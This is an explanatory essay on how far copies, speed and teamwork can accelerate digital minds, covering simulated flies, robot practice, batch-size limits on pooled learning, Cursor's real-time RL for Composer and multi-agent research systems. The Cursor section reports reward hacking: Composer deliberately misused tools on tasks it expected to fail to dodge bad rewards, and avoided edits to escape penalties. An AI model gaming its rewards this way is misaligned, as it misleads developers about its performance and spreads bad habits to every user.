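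All three simulators have to run at the same speed. For an em at 1,000 times human speed, a virtual room needs 60,000 new images per second to look as smooth as ordinary video. Simulating the physics may be harder. When Muñoz Arias tested motors in the simulated fly, the computer had to recalculate the body every hundredth of a millisecond. With steps ten times longer, the fly seemed to drift sideways because of numerical errors. With the shorter steps, running this body at 1,000 times real speed would take 100 million steps per second. A human body could probably use longer steps because it moves more slowly, but it has far more parts.

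### Simulated flies

By late 2026 several groups had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The best-known demonstration came in March from the company Eon Systems, which claims to have produced several behaviours this way (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*). In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats.

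Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons, connected according to a real fly's wiring map. But the engineers read the activity of only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. They set by hand how strongly each one would affect steering, speed or grooming, and controllers already trained to imitate real flies moved the legs. The visual input was mostly "decorative", with little influence on behaviour, and the model largely lacked learning and states such as hunger.

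Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, went further by including the nerve cord, which does for a fly roughly what the spinal cord does for us. Their model has 172,433 neurons, and they fitted none of its parameters to the task. Twenty simulated flies, which differed only in their starting conditions and random inputs, searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour and found 95% of them. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, the flies found only 18%.

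In another test, the researchers recorded the commands sent to a fly's legs during a successful run, turned the fly by 30 degrees at the start, and replayed the commands with its senses disconnected. It reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% for a fly that started at the same angle with its senses working. The behaviour clearly depended on a continuous exchange with the surroundings, as the embodied view would predict, but that exchange worked even though the body and the surroundings were both software.

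It is less clear how much of the navigation came from the fly's wiring. The simulated brain produced a single number for how attractive an odour was, and a rule written by the researchers used this number to turn the fly towards or away from the stronger smell. Minnick and colleagues say their experiments do not show that the wiring computes the turn. Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system, and the rebuilt fly found 22.8 of the 32 sources on average, somewhat fewer than the original. With the rule switched off, it found 1.9, no better than a random walk. With the rule on and the number fixed at a positive value, a fly with shuffled wiring did as well as an intact one.

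So the wiring made the odour attractive, and people supplied the method of reaching it. Learning could change that attraction. When Minnick and colleagues weakened certain synapses, as a punishment signal would, none of 20 flies reached an odour source that all of them had reached before. But in the unmodified network, punishment had almost the same effect without an odour, because the neurons that should respond to odours were always active. The flies learned to avoid the odour specifically only after the researchers reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value.

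Muñoz Arias also ran models of two complete fly nervous systems, one female and one male, and recorded what each could do without engineered help. Sugar on the mouthparts made both flies extend the proboscis, and a leg joint resisted when pushed. Neither fly could hold itself up or coordinate its six legs. In the air, a fly without an engineered controller tipped over within about a quarter of a second.

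Replacing the simulated muscles with other actuators hardly affected the leg reflex, which survived in 39 of 40 tests, but it did change walking speed. With an engineered controller coordinating the legs, the model of the male fly's brain walked the body at 14 millimetres per second using an idealised source of force and at 5 using simulated muscles, although the brain model ran at the same speed in both cases.

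A group at the Janelia research campus in the United States is connecting a virtual fly's nerves and muscles in more detail. 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that the group linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control it, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons. When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord showed activity similar to that in living flies. The model uses machine learning to fill in what the wiring map leaves out.

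Training makes these models perform better but makes the results harder to interpret. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's wiring into a controller for a simulated body. Yet Minnick and colleagues cite an experiment in which a worm's wiring, connected to a fly's body through a trained decoder, made the body walk like a fly. The walking in that case must have come mostly from the decoder. Many of the popular videos have the same problem. Mineault reports that the fly in the Beat Saber video had learned a single music track and made little use of what it saw.

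None of these flies meets the standard that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a minimal brain emulation. That standard requires connections that can grow and disappear, several interacting systems of chemical signals, neurons made of multiple compartments, and nearly a whole body. The fly models mostly treat each neuron as a single point and keep its connections fixed.

Larger brains are much further off. The biggest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped at the level of synapses is about 0.2% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified simulation of the entire mouse brain would need one to two terabytes of memory. A single modern chip could do the arithmetic but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. Images of a whole human brain at the necessary resolution would fill at least two billion terabytes. Mapping a neuron in a young zebrafish now costs about $100,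 and at that price the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Human neurons are larger and more complicated, so the cost today would be higher.

Some researchers hope to model the human brain without such a map. Stanford has announced a "digital twin" of the brain, which scientists will train on data they plan to collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). A model trained this way might only simulate a brain rather than emulate it.

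### Practising in simulation

A mind with a new body has to learn to use it. The evidence on this comes from robots controlled by AI models, which can practise in a simulation or with real hardware.

Simulated practice benefits from both copying and speed. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a model to turn a block in a robot hand to a target position. Using 6,144 processor cores, the model gained about a hundred years of simulated experience in 50 hours, or about 17,500 hours of practice per hour of real time. Nearly all of this gain came from running many simulations at once, since each core simulated the hand at just under three times real speed.

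The model performed much worse on the real hand than in simulation. OpenAI counted how many target positions it reached in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck, and stopped each trial at 50. The median was 50 in simulation and 13 on the real hand. No simulator reproduces friction, weight or motor behaviour exactly, and the model had learned to rely on some of the simulator's errors.

OpenAI limited this loss by randomly varying the block's size, the friction and many other properties of the simulation, so that the model had to learn movements that worked in every version. A model trained without this variation had a median of zero successful rotations on the real hand. Training with the variation took about a hundred years of simulated experience, compared with about three without it. The extra training was worthwhile because simulated experience is easy to produce.

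Simulated training has since come to need less computing. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo and colleagues trained walking controllers for two humanoid robots in 15 minutes on one graphics card, by running thousands of simulated robots in parallel. Walking is easier to simulate than handling objects, because feet touch the ground in fairly predictable ways, while fingers slide and press on an object at many points at once.

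### Practising with real robots

Real practice avoids these errors but can't run faster than the robot moves, so getting more of it in a day requires more robots. In *QT-Opt* (2018), by Kalashnikov and colleagues, seven robot arms practised picking up objects for a total of 800 hours over four months, and all seven contributed to training one model. The model then picked up objects that weren't used in training in 96% of attempts, compared with 78% for an earlier method.

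Practice is partly serial, so Amdahl's limit applies to it. An arm that has learned something makes better attempts, and it learns more from those than from random grabbing. 800 arms could have made all the attempts in an hour, but most would have been clumsy beginner's attempts, and the arms would have learned less from them.

Good teaching can reduce the amount of practice a robot needs. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo and colleagues had a person take over the controls whenever the robot went wrong. After one to two and a half hours of real practice per task, their robots succeeded almost every time at jobs such as pushing a memory module into its slot on a circuit board. Robots that only imitated human demonstrations succeeded about half as often. A few hours with a teacher may teach a robot more than a very long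 time alone in an imperfect simulation, but we can't compare these hours directly with OpenAI's hundred years, because the tasks differed and each of Luo's robots had to learn only one.

A fast em could perhaps teach itself. At a speed factor of 1,000, it would experience a robot arm's ten-second attempt as almost three hours, in which it could watch for mistakes and plan the next attempt. It would then need fewer attempts, though each would take just as long. While it waited, it could also practise in a simulation, and use the result of each real attempt to correct the simulation's errors. For this practice to feel normal to the em, the simulation would have to run 1,000 times faster than real time, about 350 times faster than OpenAI's ran on each processor core in 2018.

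## Copies that pool what they learn

The seven robot arms that Kalashnikov and colleagues used all contributed to one model, so each arm benefited from what the others had practised. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, considers this kind of sharing one of the two great advantages that digital minds have over people. In the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, which he gave in June 2025, he writes that it makes them "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

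In a podcast transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton explains how copies of a model can pool what they learn. Many copies run on different machines, and each sees different data. Each copy works out how it would change its weights to learn from that data. The copies then share these changes, and all of them apply the average. Every copy then has the same weights and has learned something from data that only the others saw.

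People can't pool what they learn this way because no two brains have the same wiring, so the strength of a synapse in one brain is no use in another. A teacher has to put what she knows into words, and her student has to learn from those words by changing his own brain. R&D World quotes Hinton asking an audience to imagine that each of them could take a course in a different subject and share the results.

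When copies of a model with a trillion connections share weights, Hinton says, each exchange involves roughly a trillion bits. A person would need over 3,000 years to communicate that much at the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human thought and action. AI models can also learn as a student does, by imitating another model's outputs. Researchers call this distillation. *Modern GLOM* (2026) follows Hinton in pointing out that copies exchange far more information by sharing weights than by distillation.

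But the trillion bits overstate how much the copies learn. Suppose one copy reads a 1,000-word article. It calculates the change to its weights from the article and from its current weights, which the other copies already have, so the change can't contain more new information than the article does. At about one bit per letter, that is roughly 5,000 bits. The copy could forward the article and let the others calculate the same change, so averaging mainly saves them the work of studying it. Only one of a million copies has to read a book for all of them to learn from it, whereas a million people would each have to read it.

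Sharing weights also requires digital hardware. The abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) contrasts digital computers, which use a lot of energy but can all run exactly the same model, with low-power analog devices, which would learn to exploit the quirks of their own components. What one such device learned would be of little use on another. Emulations would run on digital hardware too, but the evidence on averaging comes from AI models, and averaging the changes to emulations' synapses might damage their memories, as with Parfit's student.

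### 2,500 years of learning in a day

Steinhardt's 2023 forecast for 2030, which credits Hinton with the argument, estimates how much many copies could learn this way. He expects that at least a million copies of a model could learn in parallel at human speed, and he supports this with two estimates. First, the computing power used to train the model would be enough for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. If training took no more than 1.2 years, the same hardware could run at least 1.5 million copies at once. Second, if 250 million people used a chatbot each day, he thinks they might request about a million person-days of text. That would be about 2,700 years of learning per day, which Steinhardt gives as 2,500.

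However, a million copies that each work for one day do not gain the equivalent of 2,500 years of experience. A doctor who has practised for thirty years has seen some treatments fail long after they seemed to work, which a million copies that each see patients for one day will not have seen. Experienced people also choose what to learn next. They notice a gap in what they know, read about it, try something and build on the result. Copies that answer users' questions learn from whatever users send them, and people mostly ask a model to do things they expect it to do well, so the copies may get the least practice at the tasks where they most need to improve.

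This objection is slightly too strong, because the copies could share their changes many times during the day. A copy that started work in the afternoon would already have what the others learned that morning. How much the copies learn in a day depends on how many updates they can make and how much experience each update can use. Steinhardt thought that learning from so many copies at once would waste little, because developers already train on batches of millions and research on the critical batch size predicts little loss of efficiency below a certain size.

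### How much one update can use

In training, a program calculates a gradient for each example, which shows how to change the model's weights to reduce its error on that example fastest. Because the gradients differ, the program averages them over a batch of examples and then changes the weights once, completing one training step. If a million copies each study one example and average their changes, the result is the same as one step with a batch of a million examples. We can therefore use measurements of how batch size affects training to work out how many copies can usefully learn together.

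Averaging helps because it reduces noise. Suppose a weight should rise by 1 unit, but the changes computed from individual examples have a standard deviation of 10. A single example is almost useless. The average change over 100 examples has a standard deviation of 1, which is still as large as the needed change. With 10,000 examples the standard deviation falls to 0.1, and further examples can hardly improve the step.

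McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, call the balance point the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the individual gradients divided by the square of the true gradient, with both added up over all the weights. In the example above it is 10²/1² = 100. They calculate that the best possible progress from one step with a batch of size *B* is:

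progress = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale/*B*)

From this they derive two formulas for a whole training run. Let *S* be the number of steps and *E* the number of examples that a model needs to reach some level of performance:

*S* = *S*min × (1 + *B*c/*B*)

*E* = *E*min × (1 + *B*/*B*c)

*S*min is the number of steps needed with batches of unlimited size, and *E*min is the number of examples needed with very small batches. The theory predicts that the critical batch size, *B*c = *E*min/*S*min, will be close to the noise scale.

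| Batch size | Steps, compared with the minimum | Examples, compared with the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth of *B*c | 11 | 1.1 |
| *B*c | 2 | 2 |
| 10 × *B*c | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 × *B*c | 1.01 | 101 |

Increasing the batch size from the critical value to ten times that value reduces the number of steps from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum, a factor of about 1.8, but uses 5.5 times as much data. Another tenfold increase reduces the steps by only 8%.

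The number of steps again follows Amdahl's law. It is the sum of *S*min, which adding copies cannot reduce, and *S*min × *B*c/*B*, which is inversely proportional to the number of copies. Faster copies would shorten every step, including those in *S*min, if the data arrived quickly enough.

The critical batch size varies widely by task. McCandlish and colleagues found values from 20, for a small model compressing pictures of house numbers, to over 10 million, for one playing the video game Dota 2. They expect harder tasks to have larger values because the examples have less in common. R&D World quotes Hinton as saying that thousands of copies can get thousands of times more knowledge into the system than one. His estimate is about right below the critical batch size but much too optimistic above it.

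The formulas also assume that the examples are independent. If ten thousand users ask about the same bug on the same morning, ten thousand copies learn roughly what a few would have learned. Conversely, if only one copy in a million discovers something, its change makes up a millionth of the average, so the other copies will barely learn it. A written note might spread the discovery much better.

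### What newer measurements have changed

The shape of the trade-off between steps and data has held up fairly well. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that it fitted language models of several sizes, although less well for very small batches. The noise scale has been less reliable for predicting the critical batch size.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They trained saved versions of two language models, taken from different points in training, on 2 billion more tokens with different batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not make the model noticeably worse. The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, grew quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders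 of magnitude.

In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected measurements from 433 training runs and found that the noise scale tended to underestimate the critical batch size for models that generate text or images and overestimate it for models that classify images. McCandlish and colleagues had warned that their simple version of the noise scale assumes, unrealistically, that the model's error curves equally in every direction as the weights change. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the noise scale as a useful intuition, not an exact estimate.

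Merrill and colleagues' result implies that a digital mind gains the least from having many copies when it is just starting to learn. Early in training, most examples probably push the weights in similar directions, so a few are enough. Later, what remains to be learned is more varied. Merrill and colleagues started with a small batch and doubled it twice as the critical batch size grew. Their model finished slightly better than the original, with 43% fewer training steps.

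According to Bergsma and colleagues, the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data and doesn't depend on the size of the model. They cite an earlier fit for a model with 302 million weights, which put the critical batch size at 22.91 × *D*^0.47 tokens for a training run of *D* tokens. This gives about 10 million tokens for a run of a trillion tokens and 30 million for a run of ten trillion. Ten times as much data can therefore keep about three times as many copies busy, but the number of steps also rises more than threefold. The fit uses a stricter definition of the critical batch size, the point where training needs 1.2 times the minimum amount of data rather than twice the minimum. Extending the fit to runs this large gives a rough guess.

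The 2018 formulas also imply that training makes the best use of its data with a batch of one example, which is wrong in practice. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposes a different law for the model's final error, or loss:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*M*^β + *C*/*K*^γ

Here *N* is the size of the model, *M* the batch size and *K* the number of steps, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data (so *E* and *B* have new meanings). Small batches and short runs both add to the error, so for a fixed amount of data the best batch is neither very small nor very large. Its size grows roughly as the amount of data to the power 0.57. However many copies a developer adds, they can remove only the term with *M*, so a model that has taken few steps still has the error *C*/*K*^γ.

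The useful batch size also depends on how engineers train the model and what they want it to do well. *Momentum in large-batch training* (2026) finds that one common kind of momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, increases the critical batch size. For a model of users' behaviour, *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) puts the critical batch size at about 570 for overall accuracy, but a third of that for getting the top few recommendations right. The number of copies that can pool their learning efficiently could therefore differ from one skill to another.

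All of this mostly concerns learning from existing text or images. Copies that learn on the job do something closer to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with batches of different sizes. With batches of 512 to 8,192 answers per step, the model learned about equally well from the same total number of answers, so the largest of these batches needed about a sixteenth as many steps as the smallest. At 16,384 answers this no longer held. The result also depended on making larger changes to the model at each step as the batch grew. When they doubled the batch without doing this, the model needed 67% more answers to reach the same score.

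Steinhardt's million copies would be far above these limits unless they updated very often. At 8 tokens per second each, they would produce Merrill and colleagues' 17 million tokens in about two seconds, and about 8,600 times that much in five hours. If they updated only once in that time, nearly all of the extra experience would be redundant for that update. Reinforcement learning on difficult jobs may have a much larger critical batch size, as Dota 2 did, but the batch size would have to be thousands of times larger to change this.

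### Keeping copies close enough to average

Updating every two seconds would require moving a great deal of data. Engineers often store each change as a 16-bit number, so the changes to a trillion weights total two terabytes. Fast links inside a data centre can move this in seconds, but a connection of 100 gigabits per second between two distant sites takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes ten seconds, sites that exchange their changes after every step spend 94% of their time on the transfer.

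The usual remedy is to exchange changes less often. Each site takes, say, 100 steps on its own data and then sends the total change, which is no larger than the change from a single step. The sites then wait for 160 seconds after every 1,000 seconds of training, or 14% of the time. Engineers can also send less precise numbers. With one bit per weight, as in Hinton's figure of a trillion bits, the exchange takes ten seconds but conveys only whether each weight should go up or down.

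Between exchanges, the copies' weights drift apart. A little drift does no harm, but averaging copies that have drifted far apart can produce a model worse than any of them. Suppose a tiny model multiplies two weights and should output 4. If one copy has the weights 2 and 2 and another has 2.2 and 1.82, the averages are 2.1 and 1.91, which multiply to about 4.01. If one copy has drifted to 1 and 4 and the other to 4 and 1, both still output 4, but the averages are 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25. Two copies of a large network can also come to use different weights for the same job, and their average then does that job badly.

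Merging specialists is harder still. Suppose ten copies each learn a different skill by changing a different set of weights. Averaging keeps only a tenth of each change, because the other nine copies left those weights alone. Engineers can instead add the changes together, which works if the skills use separate weights, but if the weights overlap, one skill can degrade another. A doubt like Hanson's about merging ten specialised ems therefore applies to AI models, although engineers can at least try merging the models and test the result.

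### A coding model that learns from its users

In March 2026 Cursor, a maker of programming tools, described a system that pools what one model learns from many users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. It turns users' reactions into rewards, uses these to update all the model's weights, then tests the new version and releases it.

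The instances send back records of their work, and a central system calculates one change to the weights for all of them. In Hinton's description, each instance calculates its own change. Averaging those changes gives the same result as the central calculation if both use the same data and starting weights.

Cursor measured the gains by giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are useful but small for the amount of experience behind them. At Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens per working day, a person would need about 17 years to think through a single billion tokens. Some of Composer's tokens will be code it only had to read, and it was already trained to program. Even so, a person with 17 more years of experience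 would probably have improved by more than 2 or 3%.

One reason is that users' reactions contain little information. Whether somebody keeps an edit provides at most one bit, and people discard good edits for reasons unrelated to their quality. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and they need large batches to see progress. Large batches are especially valuable when each update takes hours. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 160,000 answers would make 156 steps at 1,024 answers per step, but about 20 at 8,192. At five hours per step, the smaller batches would take about a month and the larger ones about four days.

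Running Composer faster would shorten this cycle only slightly. Users now react within about an hour, and Jackson and colleagues expect the wait to grow as the model takes on longer tasks. They also expect the feedback to become clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit.

Pooling spreads bad habits as efficiently as good ones. Cursor at first threw out training examples in which Composer had used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad reward. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Every user gets such a habit with the next release, so errors are correlated across copies.

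### Forgetting

Few AI models learn continuously in this way. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that most machine learning transfers human knowledge to "static, non-learning AI" (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI is entering its 'era of experience'*, 2025). An instance of such a model can use information from a conversation during that conversation, but its weights don't change, so the next instance starts without that information.

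One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new can erase something old. It happens because different skills use the same weights. Consider a model with two weights, 1 and 0. It answers an old question using only the first weight, and the correct answer is 1, so it gets it right. It answers a new question by adding the two weights, and the correct answer is 3. Training on the new question alone raises both weights equally, to 2 and 1. The model now answers the new question correctly but gives 2 for the old one. Training on both questions would have produced weights of 1 and 2, which answer both correctly.

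Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, though this takes more computing. A large group of copies may get some of this protection without deliberate mixing. If a million copies do many different jobs, each pooled update contains examples of most of them, whereas a single worker who changes jobs stops practising the old one. The skills at greatest risk are those that users rarely need, such as recovering a damaged database.

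Cursor checks for losses by running each new version through a set of tests and releasing it only if nothing has become significantly worse. This protects the skills that the tests cover, but a small loss in some other skill could pass unnoticed, and with nearly five releases a day, small losses could add up quickly. The company can store the old weights, so it could go back to an earlier version, but it would lose everything the model had learned since.

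Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code often follows its own conventions. Such a version could learn things that would be useless or harmful elsewhere, and it would not have to suit every other user. But the more the versions differ, the less they can learn from one another by averaging, and each would have only its own organisation's users to learn from.

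## Many instances reading and searching at once

Instances of an AI model can also share findings without changing any weights, by writing reports for one another. In AI research systems of this kind, a lead instance divides a question among several other instances, called subagents, which search at the same time and report back. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such system in detail.

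### How the system answers a question

One of Anthropic's test questions was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The lead agent first plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, the text it can work with at one time. Anything beyond 200,000 tokens gets cut off, so the lead agent could otherwise lose its plan halfway through.

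It then divides the question, perhaps by giving each subagent a few of the companies. Each subagent needs an objective, a report format, advice on tools and sources, and a clear boundary between its task and the others'. The lead usually starts three to five subagents together, each with its own context, and each can run several searches at once. After every result, a subagent judges what is still missing and adjusts its next query.

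The subagents send back short reports, and the lead combines them and decides whether to order more searches. Finally, a separate instance compares the draft with the documents and adds a citation for each claim. This check can show that a page supports a claim, but not that the page is right.

Searching in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. However, the lead had to wait for every subagent in a batch to finish, and it couldn't redirect one that had gone off course. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, measure this kind of delay by counting the steps that have to follow one another:

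steps in sequence = lead's steps + steps of the slowest subagent in each batch

Suppose the lead takes 20 steps and sends out four subagents, which take 10, 10, 10 and 50 steps. That is 100 steps of work, but the lead's 20 and the longest subagent's 50 must happen in sequence, so the team is only 1.4 times as fast as one instance. If each subagent took 20 steps, the team would be 2.5 times as fast. In the main comparison by Wu and colleagues, the speedups were between 1.4 and 1.7.

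### What a team gains and what it costs

On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 working alone. The single instance failed a question about board members because it searched for them slowly, one after another.

But the team also used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. A single agent typically used about four times as many as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many. Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from searching more, rather than from dividing the work among agents.

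Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a newer comparison that gives the single instance a better chance. One instance could use up to ten million tokens per BrowseComp question, while each agent in a team of ten could use up to one million. The team answered 93.6% correctly, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single instance. The table adds results for two other Claude models from R&D World (2026) and three other models from Wu and colleagues. Test conditions differed between rows, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

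| Model | One instance | Team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.5% | 93.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| Ling-3-Flash | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Ling-3-Flash, trained to delegate | 66.5% | 73.5% |

The gains are far smaller than 90%, partly because the strongest models already answer most of these questions alone. Claude Opus 5's team still cut the remaining failures by about a third.

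Five agents were also 5.6 times as fast as the single instance with ten million tokens, and ten agents were 5.9 times as fast. The speedup with five agents was more than fivefold, probably because each had to stop at a million tokens while the single instance could continue. Doubling the team to ten saved hardly any more time but raised the cost. Anthropic calculated these times from the tokens and tool use of the busiest agent, so the figures may leave out some of the time agents spend waiting for one another. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* advertises up to 300 subagents at once but only a 4.5-fold speedup.

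Ling-3-Flash did slightly worse in a team until Wu and colleagues trained it to delegate. They had another AI model judge whether each subagent's report helped the research, misled it or did neither. Before this training, 27% of the reports helped and 13% misled. Afterwards, the figures were 32% and 10%, so most reports still made no clear difference. Simply rewarding every subagent when the final answer was right lowered the share of helpful reports to 21%, because it also rewarded misleading reports that the lead had ignored.

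Teams do badly when the parts of a task depend on one another. For this reason, Anthropic in 2025 considered most coding a poor fit for teams of agents. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that ordinary multi-agent methods did worse than a single agent on two coding tests but seemed to help with research. Some research questions are also hard to divide. To find out who taught the architect of the tallest building in an author's home town, someone must identify the town, then the building, then the architect. If three subagents each took one of these steps and started at once, only the first would have anything to search for.

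### Searching the same places

Copies of one model tend to search alike. When an early version of Anthropic's lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Other early versions sent out 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic now tells the lead agent to use one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

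In *Argus*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) show how little independent copies can add. A single copy of their search agent answered 55.0% of BrowseComp questions correctly, and a majority vote among eight copies raised this to only 56.2%. With two stronger models, voting lowered the score, from 64.0% to 60.0% and from 70.2% to 67.0%. A copy that finds an obscure page is outvoted if most of the others miss it.

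Argus instead has a second agent, the Navigator, which records the evidence and links it to the claims it supports or contradicts. The Navigator looks for unsupported claims, contradictions, and unaddressed parts of the question, then sends searchers to fill those gaps. Starting with eight searchers of the original kind, this system scored 74.5%. With 64, it scored 86.2%, but the searchers used 25.6 million tokens per question, compared with 0.4 million for a single searcher.

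When several instances rely on the same bad source, the problem is harder to notice than a repeated search, because the instances seem to agree. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each source is right 80% of the time. If three independent sources support the claim, the chance that it is true is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5%. If two of the sources copied the third, the chance is still 80%.

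Argus counts each web address only once, so eight searchers that read the same page add one piece of evidence. Counting this way doesn't help when several sites copy the same mistake. Human testers found that Anthropic's early agents preferred content farms to more authoritative sources such as academic papers. (Content farms mass-produce pages designed to rank highly in search engines.) All the subagents shared this preference, so sending out more of them wouldn't have corrected it. Anthropic had to add advice about source quality to the agents' instructions.

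### What the lead never reads

Even if every subagent reads something different and reliable, the lead agent still has to combine their reports. If 100 subagents each return 500 words, it must read 50,000 words. This serial part of the job grows with every subagent, whereas Amdahl's formula treats it as fixed.

We can work out how many readers would be best. Let *W* be the number of words to read, *r* the length of each report, *N* the number of readers and *v* everyone's reading speed. Ignoring the time spent writing:

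time = *W*/(*Nv*) + *Nr*/*v*

This is shortest when *N* = √(*W*/*r*). For a million words and 500-word reports, the best number of instances is about 45. The table assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Readers | Words for each reader | Words for the lead | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 67 hours |
| 10 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 7 hours |
| 45 | 22,000 | 22,500 | 3 hours |
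| 100 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 4 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 33 hours |

These times would apply to hypothetical emulations working at human speed. A lead that ran 100 times faster than its readers could use ten times as many of them. Another solution is to add a layer of managers. If ten managers each condensed ten reports into 500 words, 100 readers would finish in 80 minutes instead of four hours, but a detail would have to be included in two summaries instead of one to reach the lead.

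An AI lead can read 50,000 words far more quickly, and at about 66,000 tokens they fit in its context. It is more likely to lack details than time. The Navigator in Argus receives at most 21,500 tokens drawn from the searchers' 25.6 million, about one in 1,200. The organisation of a summary also affects performance. When Zhang and colleagues gave the Navigator the text of the evidence and claims without the links between them, the score with eight searchers fell from 74.5% to 69.3%.

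Details can be lost even before a subagent writes its report. In *WideSeek-R1* (2026), subagents open web pages through a tool that returns a summary written for the current query, which can leave out details unrelated to that query.

Readers are most likely to leave out details that matter only in combination. Suppose one reader finds a footnote saying that a drug slightly lowers patients' potassium, and another reads that low potassium makes a rare heart condition dangerous. Together these facts suggest that the drug could endanger patients with that condition, but neither looks important in its own document, so each reader may leave theirs out.

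Among 100 documents there are 4,950 pairs that might be connected in this way. If ten readers take ten documents each, 450 pairs, or 9%, go to the same reader. For the rest, the lead has to notice the connection from the reports. If each detail has a one-in-ten chance of getting into a report, both details needed for a connection reach the lead 1% of the time.

Follow-up questions can help a lot. If the lead learns that the drug lowers potassium, it can ask every reader whether low potassium came up anywhere else. The lead then needs only one of the two details to start with, and the chance that it receives at least one is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. This works only if the lead suspects that the detail is worth asking about and the readers still have their documents.

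### One mind reading everything

A single mind that reads all the documents could notice the connection without anyone having to report it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) states this advantage mathematically. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that a team would write from *C*. Then:

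*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Summarising can discard information about the answer but can't add any. An ideal reader with all the documents would therefore do at least as well as one with only the reports.

In practice, an AI model can fail to follow earlier instructions after reading a lot of text. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) gave a small model arithmetic problems after varying amounts of irrelevant text. With 63,000 tokens of it, about as much as 100 reports of 500 words, the model made hardly any more arithmetic mistakes than with none. But it left out the required answer line in 25.5% of its responses, compared with none when there was no extra text. The instruction to write that line had come much earlier in the input. Larger models would probably do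 better.

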